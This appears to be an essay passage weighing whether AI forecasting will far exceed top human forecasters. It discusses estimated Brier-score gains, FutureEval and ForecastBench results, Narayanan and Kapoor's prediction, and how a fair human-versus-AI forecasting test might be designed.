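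Alexander thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. To guess how far, he compares forecasting with earlier advances, including computer chess. He estimates that when a market is at 50% and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%. He admits these are rough calculations made with AI's help. For a well-calibrated AI, they would mean a Brier score of 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19 on such questions, against the market's 0.25. Even the smallest of these gains could be meaningful, since it is slightly larger than the superforecasters' measured lead over ForecastBench's market prices.

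Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be more plausible if bots stayed level with the Pros for several more seasons while AI kept improving at mathematics and programming. The last two FutureEval seasons could equally be the start of a plateau or come just before AI pulls ahead. Even a plateau would be imperfect evidence of a limit, because developers might not have found the right method yet.

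A growing AI lead over several seasons would count against the prediction if it appeared on uncertain geopolitical questions. AI's lead on ForecastBench's dataset questions is weak evidence against it, even though many of those questions concern armed conflict. The superforecasters had so many questions to answer that a simple program to calculate historical frequencies might have helped them close much of the gap.

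Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Researchers could recalibrate the human forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier questions before comparing them with the AI's. They would also have to define "simple automated tools". If the human team can consult the AI system it is competing against, it can copy its answers and never fall far behind. A fair test of the prediction would let people use search engines, spreadsheets and basic statistical programs, but not a leading language model.
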